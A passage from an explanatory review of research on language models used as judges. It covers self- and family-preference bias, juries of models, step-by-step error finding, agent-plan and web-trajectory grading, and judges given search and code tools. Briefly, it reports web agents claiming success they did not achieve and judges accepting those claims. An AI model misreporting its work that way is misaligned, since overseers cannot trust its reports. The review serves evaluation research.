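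The pairs are also only roughly equal. The two scoring models gave the same answer scores that differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Human experts agreed with the models about whether a pair was equal 79.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers had chosen close cases.

A capable judge is not necessarily neutral towards its own answers. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80 per cent of the time when the gap in quality was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were within 8 points either way.

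Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favoured themselves. They had each judge choose an answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. Bias fell by 31.5 per cent on average, with a drop of 69.9 per cent for LongCat and an average of less than 20 per cent for the other three. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. However, Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced errors in the judge's own favour on questions with known answers. A judge can find an algebra mistake by working through the answer, but there may be no mistake to find when two answers are equally good.

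### Grading against a rubric

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference among twelve judges even with rubrics, which might be expected to reduce it by tying the grade to specific criteria. They tested whether length, familiarity or recognition explained the bias, using material that included health questions from HealthBench and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

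On both benchmarks, judges favoured their own outputs more when those outputs were long, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. Familiarity explained only part of the effect. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the self-preference ratio, which is above 1 when a judge favours its own outputs, was still 1.48 on the programming problems, though only 1.03 on the health questions.

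Recognition was more closely linked to the bias. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognized, and lower for those it didn't. This doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference, because a judge may be more likely to identify an answer as its own if it already rates that answer highly.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Panickssery and colleagues swapped the author labels on summaries without changing the text. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. There was no clear effect on the other set or with Llama 2.

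*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten recent models on a task that involved no writing. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, such as descriptions of events or characters, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then graded the 300 selections on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence and two other criteria. The selections couldn't reveal a model's prose style, but a simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

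Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average grades to their own selections than to the rest. GPT-5.5, for example, graded its own 0.86 points higher. But most other judges also gave high grades to strong models' selections. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's severity, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent grades.

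This is good evidence against self-preference in this task, but weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because the task used ready-made sentences, which lack the wording that might make a model's own text familiar or recognisable.

The second experiment matched selections that a judge had graded about equally and labelled each one as either the judge's own or another language model's. The "own" label raised the grade by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. Six judges raised their grades for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised grades, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its grades under both labels.

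The effect was smaller and less uniform in a follow-up with research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall grade by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and raised grades for novelty, but lowered grades for feasibility. Evaluators can avoid the problem by leaving authorship out of the prompt. This takes more care when a model revises its own drafts, because the instructions or the conversation may identify the text as its own.

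### Preference for related models

Using a judge that wrote none of the answers prevents self-preference in the strict sense, but the judge may still favour models from its own family. In September 2026, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded answers it had written.

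Awuni and colleagues test for family preference by comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with the other three judges' support for the same answers, just as the worked example compares the judge with an unrelated one. Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, with half a point for each pair on which the judge changed its verdict after a swap. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families. That difference can't isolate family preference, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and even a fair judge would support them more.

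| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | Own judge's support for this family minus its support for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Qwen and Yi judges raise support for their own families by the same amount, but the obvious method makes Qwen look very biased and Yi neutral. On average, a judge raises support for its own family by 6.7 percentage points. Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect, though the human raters often disagreed with one another. The models date from 2024 and changed their verdict on 55.4 per cent of pairs when the answers were swapped. This inconsistency may have hidden some of the family preference.

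Familiarity again seems to be involved. The judges gave tokens in answers from their own family a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61 per cent of the effect, since an answer can be both more predictable and better.

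A model's family may also include models from other developers. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored their own and one another's captions. After adjustment for caption quality and for differences in how the judges used the scale, every model overrated its own captions. Models built on Qwen, including Molmo and Qwen's own vision model, also tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors that reuse parts of its training resources.

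### When a mixed panel helps

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of a single judge. A panel reduces a bias that only some of its members have. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the Qwen judge gives Qwen a support of 0.620, while the other three judges give it an average of 0.544. Averaging all four gives 0.563, which reduces Qwen's advantage from 7.6 points to 1.9. If every competing family has one judge on the panel, these advantages largely cancel out, but a competitor without a judge is still at a disadvantage.

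The choice of judges can affect which candidate wins. Panels in which one judge shared a model family with one of the two candidates gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Some of those differences would probably have occurred with any change of judges, especially since the judges were so inconsistent.

Adding a judge can also make the bias worse. On a scale where zero means no self-preference, Koyama and colleagues measured 1.08 for GPT-4o as a judge of captions and 3.03 for InternVL2.5. Combining the two gave 1.31, which is more biased than GPT-4o alone. A weighted combination of five models scored 0.15, but adding two more raised the score to 0.42. The researchers selected the five-model combination because its score was closest to zero, so it might do less well on new data. It still overrated one member's captions and underrated another's. Its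 agreement with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one test set and lower on the other.

A panel's votes, like repeated votes by a single judge, can't remove a bias that all its members share. Judges built on the same base model may be counted as independent but favour the same answers. Even unrelated models may share a preference for machine-written text. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, all three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. Those human summaries may have been worse, but lower quality can't explain why judges preferred wrong model-written code in the coding pairs discussed later. Tools may not remove such preferences either, since there are hints of self-preference in judges that use them.

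## Judging long, multi-step work in one reading

A judge that ignores the order, style and authorship of answers can still reach a wrong verdict because it didn't check the work closely enough or had no way to check it. Critics of single-pass judging tend to call all such failures shallow reasoning, a term that covers three problems. Longer reasoning can't fix all three.

### Three meanings of shallow judging

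Suppose an agent has to add up twenty invoices, leave out travel costs and enter the total in a spreadsheet. It submits its working and reports that it has finished. A judge might pass a wrong total because it read the sum without redoing it, even though it had all the information it needed. A judge that has to grade the arithmetic, the layout, the tone and six other criteria at once might overlook a train ticket among the invoices. Or the total might be right but the spreadsheet empty, which the judge can't tell from the submitted text.

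Longer reasoning can in principle make up for too little computation, because the judge can redo the sum. It can also help with a long list of criteria if the judge works through them one at a time, although a separate call for each criterion might do the same. It can't supply missing evidence, because a single-pass verdict depends only on the supplied text. If 100 agents submit identical reports but only 80 of their spreadsheets contain the total, a judge that only reads the reports can't be expected to get more than 80 right. Longer reasoning might lead it to the best guess, but it can't identify the 20 spreadsheets without the total.

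### Checking a solution takes computation

JudgeBench mainly tests whether a judge can work through a problem, since each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model. In the original results, GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent when it only stated a preference, and 56.6 per cent when it first wrote its own answer and then analysed the other two. Random choices would score only 25 per cent under JudgeBench's rule, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing this performance as barely better than guessing.

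OpenAI's o3-mini allows a cleaner test of extra thinking, because developers can set the same model to reason for a shorter or longer time.

| JudgeBench category | Pairs | o3-mini, low effort (%) | o3-mini, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 42 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| All | 350 | 70.6 | 80.9 |

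The judge got 36 more pairs right at the longer setting, including 20 reasoning puzzles but only seven pairs from the much larger knowledge category. This is consistent with extra thinking helping a judge derive an answer but doing little when it lacks a fact. Some knowledge questions also involve calculation, so the categories don't fully separate these two cases.

A model's judging accuracy was usually close to the share of the same questions it could solve itself. The most important exception for tools is code, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1 per cent of the problems but judged only 64.3 per cent of the pairs correctly. Following someone else's program by reading it seems to be harder than writing one that works, at least for models of that period. The best judges have since done much better on JudgeBench as a whole, and Norman and colleagues report 95.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

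JudgeBench tests only whether a judge can pick the right answer, while *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the MT-Bench team) tests whether it can find where a solution goes wrong. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from primary school to olympiad level. For each one, the judge has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. At least three had to agree on each label, and the researchers dropped about 30 per cent of solutions because the experts couldn't agree.

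One solution in the set uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview found the error by trying θ = 30° and seeing that the two sides were opposites. It needed enough computation to test the claim, but no tool.

ProcessBench's F1 differs from the F1 described earlier. It is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A judge that passes every solution gets 0 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second, so its F1 is zero. In the first results, GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size and from the same developer as QwQ, scored 49.3. Training to reason at length probably accounts for much of the gap between QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B, though the two models may differ in other ways. Every model scored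 lower on harder problems. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 on primary-school problems to 53.5 on the hardest olympiad set.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5 per cent of those to primary-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8 per cent in the hardest set. A judge that compares only the final answer with an answer key would pass all of these flawed solutions.

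Researchers now use ProcessBench largely to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large set of step labels, performed best overall among the models compared. A model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly. These are specialised models, so their scores don't show how well a 2026 frontier model would do as a general judge.

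### A small error rate over twenty steps

Checking every step creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose a judge checks a solution step by step and rejects the solution if it objects to any step. If the judge has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step, it will pass a correct 20-step solution about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). To pass 95 per cent of such solutions, it could wrongly object to only about one correct step in 390.

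Wrongly objecting to correct steps also makes the judge worse at locating real errors. If the first error is in the tenth step, there is a 37 per cent chance that the judge has already objected to at least one of the nine correct steps before it. Under the ProcessBench rule, the judge would therefore name the right step at most 63 per cent of the time, even if it recognised every real error. Most ProcessBench solutions are shorter than this. The same judge would pass about 66 per cent of correct solutions with eight steps.

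In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. A judge that misunderstands a theorem may object each time the solution uses it, and one that misreads the question may object to every step that relies on the correct reading. These false objections cluster in some solutions, so more of the others have none. Suppose the judge wrongly objects to 1 per cent of the steps in four-fifths of the correct solutions and to 21 per cent in the remaining fifth. The average is still 5 per cent, but the judge passes about 66 per cent of correct 20-step solutions, compared with 36 per cent if the rate were 5 per cent in every solution.

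So the simple calculation probably overstates how often a judge rejects long, correct work. But errors of this kind are also harder to remove, because repeated checks wouldn't help a judge that has the theorem wrong. If the errors were purely random, checking each step three times and taking the majority verdict would cut a 5 per cent error rate to 0.7 per cent, and the judge would then pass 86 per cent of correct solutions.

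A judge and the model whose work it grades can likewise miss the same errors. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3 per cent on the first set to 44.8 on the second, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9. Part of Claude's drop comes from keeping only questions that Claude had answered inconsistently.

### Grading tool plans in AgentJudgeBench

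Unlike self-contained mathematical solutions, agents' work has dependencies on tools. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges handle these dependencies. Each of its 3,808 synthetic business tasks has a user query, a list of 8 to 19 available tools and a reference plan of two to five tool calls. Five models wrote plans, and six judges graded them twice, with and without the reference plan in the prompt. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

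Nobody runs the plans, so the judge grades them without seeing results. The plans are also fairly short. The difficulty comes from calls that depend on one another and from vaguer wording in the medium and hard versions of each query.

The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four criteria: the choice of tools, the parameter names, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A rule-based scorer grades the plan on the same criteria by comparing it with the reference. If the scorer gives p and the judge gives ℓ, the match on that criterion is 1 − |p − ℓ|. The judge's alignment is the average match, expressed as a percentage, so it measures agreement with the scorer rather than accuracy.

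In one of the study's examples, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual. The reference plan measures how unusual the time was, then the amount, and then combines the two. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the same three calls but put the amount first. The order of the first two calls doesn't affect the result, but the scorer compares the plans position by position, so it gave 0.33 for order. QwQ-32B gave the plan full marks on all four criteria, and its alignment on this plan was 83.3 per cent.

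### The ceiling on hard queries

Alignment fell from easy to hard queries for every judge and every plan-writing model, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast without the reference. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, for example, QwQ-32B's alignment fell from 96.6 to 87.5 per cent with the reference and from 95.6 to 84.4 per cent without it. Verma and colleagues report that all six judges score between 77 and 82 per cent on hard queries without a reference. They call this a structural ceiling that more capable models can't overcome.

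The detailed results vary more widely, from 69.0 to 84.6 per cent. The band describes each judge's average across the five plan-writing models, and these averages lie between 77.9 and 79.7 per cent. The judges score very similarly, and alignment depends far more on which model wrote the plan than on which model judged it.

This could happen because a judge that gives 1 for everything without reading would get an alignment equal to the average grade that the scorer gives the plans. Its match on each criterion is 1 − |p − 1| = p, where p is the scorer's grade. The table compares this alignment with that of the real judges on hard queries, using the study's figures.

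| Model that wrote the plans | Average of the six judges, no reference (%) | A judge that always gives 1 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3 | 84.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4 | 80.0 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2 | 74.4 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5 | 72.9 | +6.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.6 | 65.5 | +5.1 |

On plans from the two strongest writers, the six judges did about as well as a baseline that gives every plan a 1 without reading it. Differences of about a point mean little, since the averaging method can shift figures by up to 1.5 points. The judges' decline from easy to hard queries also looks similar to the baseline's. They lost about 11 points on Llama 3.3 70B's plans, and the baseline would have lost 11.6 simply because plans for harder queries are worse.

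The prompt encourages this behaviour by instructing judges without a reference to default to a score of 1.0 unless there is a clear structural violation. Verma and colleagues recognise this as one possible cause of the ceiling, so they reran the hard queries with a default of 0.5. Average alignment rose by at most 1 point for the three best-performing models, by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B. They conclude that task difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling when capable models produce the plans.

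That result suggests that judges can't tell which of the stronger plans will lose marks, but it doesn't show why. Some of the marks depend on the order of interchangeable calls, as in the purchase example, and a judge can't work out from the query which order the reference uses. The vaguer queries may also allow plans other than the reference. Three models checked 198 of the rewritten tasks, and they all agreed in only 77 per cent of cases that the hard query still called for the reference plan. Nearly all the doubts came from GPT-5.4.

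Having people grade the hard plans without the reference would show whether a better judge is possible. The study's human check doesn't show this, because the annotators saw both the reference and the scorer's grades. They accepted 92.7 per cent of those grades.

Extra reasoning made almost no difference in this set-up. Switching on QwQ-32B's reasoning never raised its alignment by more than 0.3 points. This does not hold for all judging tasks, since o3-mini gained a lot from reasoning on JudgeBench. The judge's instructions in AgentJudgeBench are to ignore parameter values and to prefer full marks, which leaves little for it to work out.

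### Rubrics and separate criteria

The largest gain in AgentJudgeBench came from a more detailed prompt. The standard prompt includes a rubric that defines each of the four criteria and explains when to give 0, 0.5 or 1, while a free-form version asks only for four scores between 0 and 1. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B's plans and could see the reference, the rubric raised the judge's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With QwQ-32B as the judge and SmolLM3-3B as the writer, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy queries and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Verma and colleagues therefore treat the benefit as dependent on the judge and the writer.

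This is weak evidence that judges do worse with too many criteria, since both prompts require all four grades at once. The rubric also includes details of how the scorer works, such as that placeholder values are always valid. A judge given those details should agree with the scorer more often, even if it checks the plan no more carefully. A better test would use the same rubric throughout and compare grading all four criteria in one call with grading each in a separate call.

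One judge in the study, Prometheus 2, did grade each criterion in a separate call, because it can't score four criteria together. Its alignment was 20 to 30 points lower than the other judges', but it is an older model trained specially for grading, and it differs too much from them for the gap to show whether splitting the criteria helps or hurts.

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) combines grades on several weighted criteria into one verdict and tests this method on JudgeBench. In one example, direct scoring produced a tie, while the weighted criteria favoured one of the answers. Breaking a tie helps only if the favoured answer is correct, which can be checked on a benchmark with known answers.

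Splitting a verdict into criteria has the same weakness as checking a solution step by step. If work must satisfy all of 20 criteria, and the judge has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it on each one, the judge again passes only 36 per cent of the good work. Averaging the grades avoids this, but then a fatal flaw in one criterion takes only a twentieth off the total.

### When a reference answer lowers the score

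A reference plan gives a judge information it otherwise lacks, and adding one helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. But it lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the loss was in the grades for order, where Gemini's alignment fell from 80.4 to 64.2 per cent.

Verma and colleagues attribute this to over-anchoring, meaning that the two judges rely too heavily on the reference and mark down workable plans that follow a different order. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scorer marks down those plans too. A judge that did the same should have agreed with the scorer more, unless it took off far more marks.

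Their detailed examples instead show the reference making the judge too lenient. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life, but the plan leaves out the shelf life. Gemini gave the plan full marks for order with the reference in view and half marks without it, while the scorer gave 0.67. The researchers picked such examples from 1,322 cases in which the grade with the reference was higher than the scorer's, so the examples can't show whether leniency or strictness is more common overall.

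They also gave the judges a reference plan from a different task. On hard queries, Gemini's alignment was 78.9 per cent with either the right or the wrong reference and 84.6 per cent with none. They take this as confirmation of anchoring, but a judge that compared plans with the reference should have done much worse with one from another task. It seems more likely that the presence of any reference, or the other differences in wording between the two prompts, changed how Gemini graded. With the wrong reference, QwQ-32B scored within 0.2 points of its result without one, so it apparently identified the plan as irrelevant.

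### Trajectories from web agents

AgentJudgeBench covers agents' work only up to the plan. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 1,302 complete trajectories from web agents attempting tasks such as buying products, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and labelled each trajectory a success or a failure. A second expert also labelled a subset, and the two experts agreed 89.3 per cent of the time.

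The main measure is precision, the share of trajectories passed by the judge that succeeded. None of the twelve judges reached 70 per cent. GPT-4o came closest, with 69.8 per cent precision and 83.1 per cent recall. The rule-based checks that come with the web tasks had 83.8 per cent precision but only 55.9 per cent recall. They often missed successes because they required exact wording.

These precision figures also depend on how often the agents succeed. A judge that passes 80 per cent of successes and 15 per cent of failures has a precision of about 70 per cent when 30 per cent of the trajectories are successes, and 89 per cent when 60 per cent are. The agents in the benchmark date from early 2025 and failed most of the tasks, so a judge with the same pass rates for successes and failures would have a higher precision on better agents' trajectories.

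Lù and colleagues designed a judge that assesses success, side effects and repetition in one response. An earlier judge assesses only success. When both used GPT-4o and a final screenshot, the three-question judge had slightly higher precision (68.1 per cent against 67.6) and higher recall. The prompts differ in other ways, but these results show no sign that the two extra questions overloaded the judge.

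Some of the judges' mistakes came from missing evidence and others from poor reading. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without screenshots accepted this claim, with little other evidence to check it against. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added it to the cart, reported that it had done so, and stopped. The judge marked the purchase as complete, even though the agent's message showed that it wasn't. More careful reading could have caught the second mistake but probably not the first.

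Adding evidence to the prompt had mixed effects. With only the agent's actions and reasoning, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7 per cent. Adding a screenshot of the final page raised this to 64.5, and adding a text description of the page's structure instead raised it to 61.5. With both, precision was 62.1, which is 2.4 points lower than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted the judge, though a difference this small could easily be chance. A final screenshot also shows only what was on the screen when the agent stopped. It may show a full cart but not whether an order went through, which a judge with access to the shop could look up.

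## Adding web search and code execution to a judge

Web search lets a judge look up facts it doesn't know, and code execution lets it run a program instead of working out the program's behaviour by reading it. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges both tools and found large gains in accuracy on some kinds of answers and small gains or losses on others. Much of the difference depends on how good the judge was without tools.

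### How the system reaches a verdict

The system compares two answers to the same prompt. It starts with a domain assessment, in which a language model reads each answer and fills in a form for each tool. The code form covers whether the text might benefit from running code, and the maths form covers whether it involves arithmetic that needs careful checking. The fact-checker's form is longer and covers whether the answer contains checkable facts, whether it could come from a wiki page, whether it is really a maths solution or a word count, and how likely a web search is to help, on a scale from 0 to 5.

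The selected tools then run on each answer separately. The code tool sends the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter and instructs it to think of unit tests and run the program against them. The maths tool uses the same interpreter with a different prompt, because the general coding tool worked poorly on maths in early trials. Only the interpreter's conclusion about each answer reaches the next stage, so a badly chosen test is hard to notice later.

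For the final decision, a model receives the prompt, both answers and the tools' reports, then picks the better answer and gives a short justification. Its instructions only require it to consider the reports, so it can overrule them.

If no tool suits either answer, the system reverts to an ordinary single-pass judge so that tools aren't used on questions they can't help with. If a tool suits only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge's verdict and the tool-based one.

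This procedure matters as much as the tools. Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter directly, without the domain assessment, the tool prompts or the separate final decision. Its accuracy didn't noticeably improve on any of four datasets, and with one of the two prompts it often failed to return a verdict in a usable format. Training is another way to get a model to use tools well. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small Qwen3 judge with tools scored lower than a judge of the same size trained with reinforcement learning to call them.

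### SAFE, the fact-checker's ancestor

The fact-checking tool adapts SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, checks that it is relevant, searches the web, and decides whether the results support it. Suppose an answer about the Leaning Tower of Pisa includes the sentence "It has eight storeys and was finished in 1372." SAFE would separate the number of storeys from the date, replace "it" with the tower's name, and search for each claim.

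Findeis and colleagues' version omits the relevance check and leaves the question of which facts matter to the final decision step. It makes up to three searches per fact by default, marks each fact with a tick or a cross, and passes the marked list to that step.

Any of these steps can introduce an error. *VeriFact* (2025) points out that SAFE's rewriting sometimes changes a fact's meaning. The judge may also misread the search results or trust an unreliable page, since Findeis and colleagues' tool relies only on the model's own judgment to check web content.

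SAFE agreed with human raters on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. If that sample is typical and the raters were right in the other 24 cases, SAFE was more accurate than they were by about 14.6 percentage points (0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24)). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker, a much lower bar than a professional fact-checker.

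*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) later compared SAFE with more careful human labels. Three people with full internet access rated each of 786 facts from machine-written biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5 per cent of the facts, and it cost about $0.49 and took about 28 minutes per biography. The researchers' own simpler checker agreed on 89.3 per cent, with one search per fact instead of SAFE's five. They had an interest in this result, but they also give a plausible reason for it, which is that many of SAFE's searches returned the same pages.

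Some apparent mistakes by fact-checkers are mistakes in the labels. *DeepFact* (2026), which introduces a fact-checking agent for research reports, estimates that the agent would reach 94.7 per cent accuracy on one set of claims if experts corrected the doubtful labels. The estimate extrapolates from the experts' views on some of the disputed cases.

### Three new sets of answer pairs

Ordinary judges already scored close to 100 per cent on parts of RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs with known preferences, so Findeis and colleagues built three new sets meant to be harder.

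To build pairs of long factual answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer each of 100 questions twice, mostly in about five sentences. They then put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the worse answer gives the tower nine storeys and lists sabotage as a possible cause of the lean, while the better answer gives it eight and attributes the lean to the soil. The answers in each pair differ little in style because the same model wrote both.

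The researchers built the hard coding pairs from 310 competition problems in the APPS benchmark, each with a working solution. They had GPT-4 attempt each problem until it produced a program that failed, then paired that program with the working one.

The hard maths set has 116 school-level word problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o got wrong. Each pair contains GPT-4o's wrong answer and the benchmark's own solution. The coding and maths pairs therefore always take the right answer from the benchmark and the wrong one from an OpenAI model.

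Two of the four ordinary judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, used a simple prompt that only asks for the better text. The third was GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt, which gives longer instructions and has the model write its own answer before it compares the other two. The fourth was GPT-4 Turbo with the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the right answer, where chance is 50 per cent. The last two rows come from RewardMATH, an existing maths benchmark.

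| Answers | Ordinary judge | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78 | 80 |
| Hard coding | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Hard coding | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9 | 92.6 |

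### A better prompt gains almost as much as search

On the factual answers, the tools added 18 points to GPT-4o's score with the simple prompt, but switching to the ArenaHard prompt added 15 points without any tools. The two set-ups also extract the verdict from the model's output differently, which may account for some of the 15 points. The rest probably comes from having the model write its own answer first. A model that has just written that the tower has eight storeys is more likely to detect the error when another answer gives nine. This can only work for facts the model can get right without looking them up, so search should help more on obscure or recent subjects.

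The rise from 78 to 80 per cent doesn't show what search adds to the ArenaHard prompt. The system reverted to the ordinary judge on only 2.2 per cent of the factual pairs. On the rest, it made the final decision with its own prompt instead of ArenaHard's. Findeis and colleagues also reused the same tool runs across the ordinary judges. The scores of 81 and 80 per cent therefore come from almost the same verdicts, and the table in effect compares one tool-using judge with two ordinary ones.

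It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the searches. The fact-checker looks at each claim separately, which might help a judge even without search. Testing this would require running the same steps with the search results removed.

They also had three people judge the factual pairs. These annotators called 18 per cent of the pairs ties, and when they picked a winner they were right 76.8 per cent of the time on average. The researchers stress that the tool-using judge beat these non-experts, but GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt also did slightly better than the annotators, at 78 per cent, without looking anything up.

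### Arithmetic that code can't settle

On the hard maths pairs, the tool-using judges were right only about 56 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools did better than all of them.

One of the pairs suggests why running code may not help. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90 and makes $7.50 a year from it after costs, and the question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money. Both answers divide 90 by 7.5 and get 12. The wrong answer stops there, while the right one adds a year because Carlos only breaks even in year 12. A code interpreter would confirm the division in both answers. The mistake is in reading the question, which the judge has to do correctly before it can write a useful check.

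The selection of problems makes this worse. GPT-4o had failed every one of them, so a system that relies on GPT-4o to interpret the problem may well repeat the original mistake when checking the answer. RewardMATH's 483 problems weren't filtered this way. Findeis and colleagues paired each correct solution with a randomly chosen incorrect one, and the tool-using judge picked the correct solution in almost 93 per cent of the pairs, about 5 points more than the ArenaHard judge and 17 points more than the simple prompt. They ran the tool-using judge only once on this benchmark, but the 17-point gap is too large to attribute to an unusual run.

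Two pairs in the hard maths set are labelled wrongly. The tool-using judges consistently chose the correct answer on both and lost marks for it. The labelling errors change the scores by less than 2 points.

### Why ordinary judges preferred the faulty code

All the ordinary judges did worse than chance on the coding pairs, choosing the working program only 26 to 42 per cent of the time. Something about GPT-4's faulty programs must have made them look better to these judges.

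Findeis and colleagues suggest that self-preference may be responsible. The judges can't have been favouring their own programs, because an older version of GPT-4 wrote them and the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Family preference remains possible, since all of these are OpenAI models. The hard maths pairs are some evidence against a strong effect of authorship. GPT-4o wrote every wrong answer in that set, yet as a judge with the ArenaHard prompt it picked the benchmark's solution more than half the time. With the same prompt, it chose the working program in only 38 per cent of the coding pairs, although it had written none of the wrong answers there.

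*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) lets us compare self-preference with a bias against human code. Eight models judged whether individual functions were correct, including their own, the other models', and the benchmark's human-written solutions. The bias score is the share of functions the judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests, so a score of 0.20 means the judge's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points too high.

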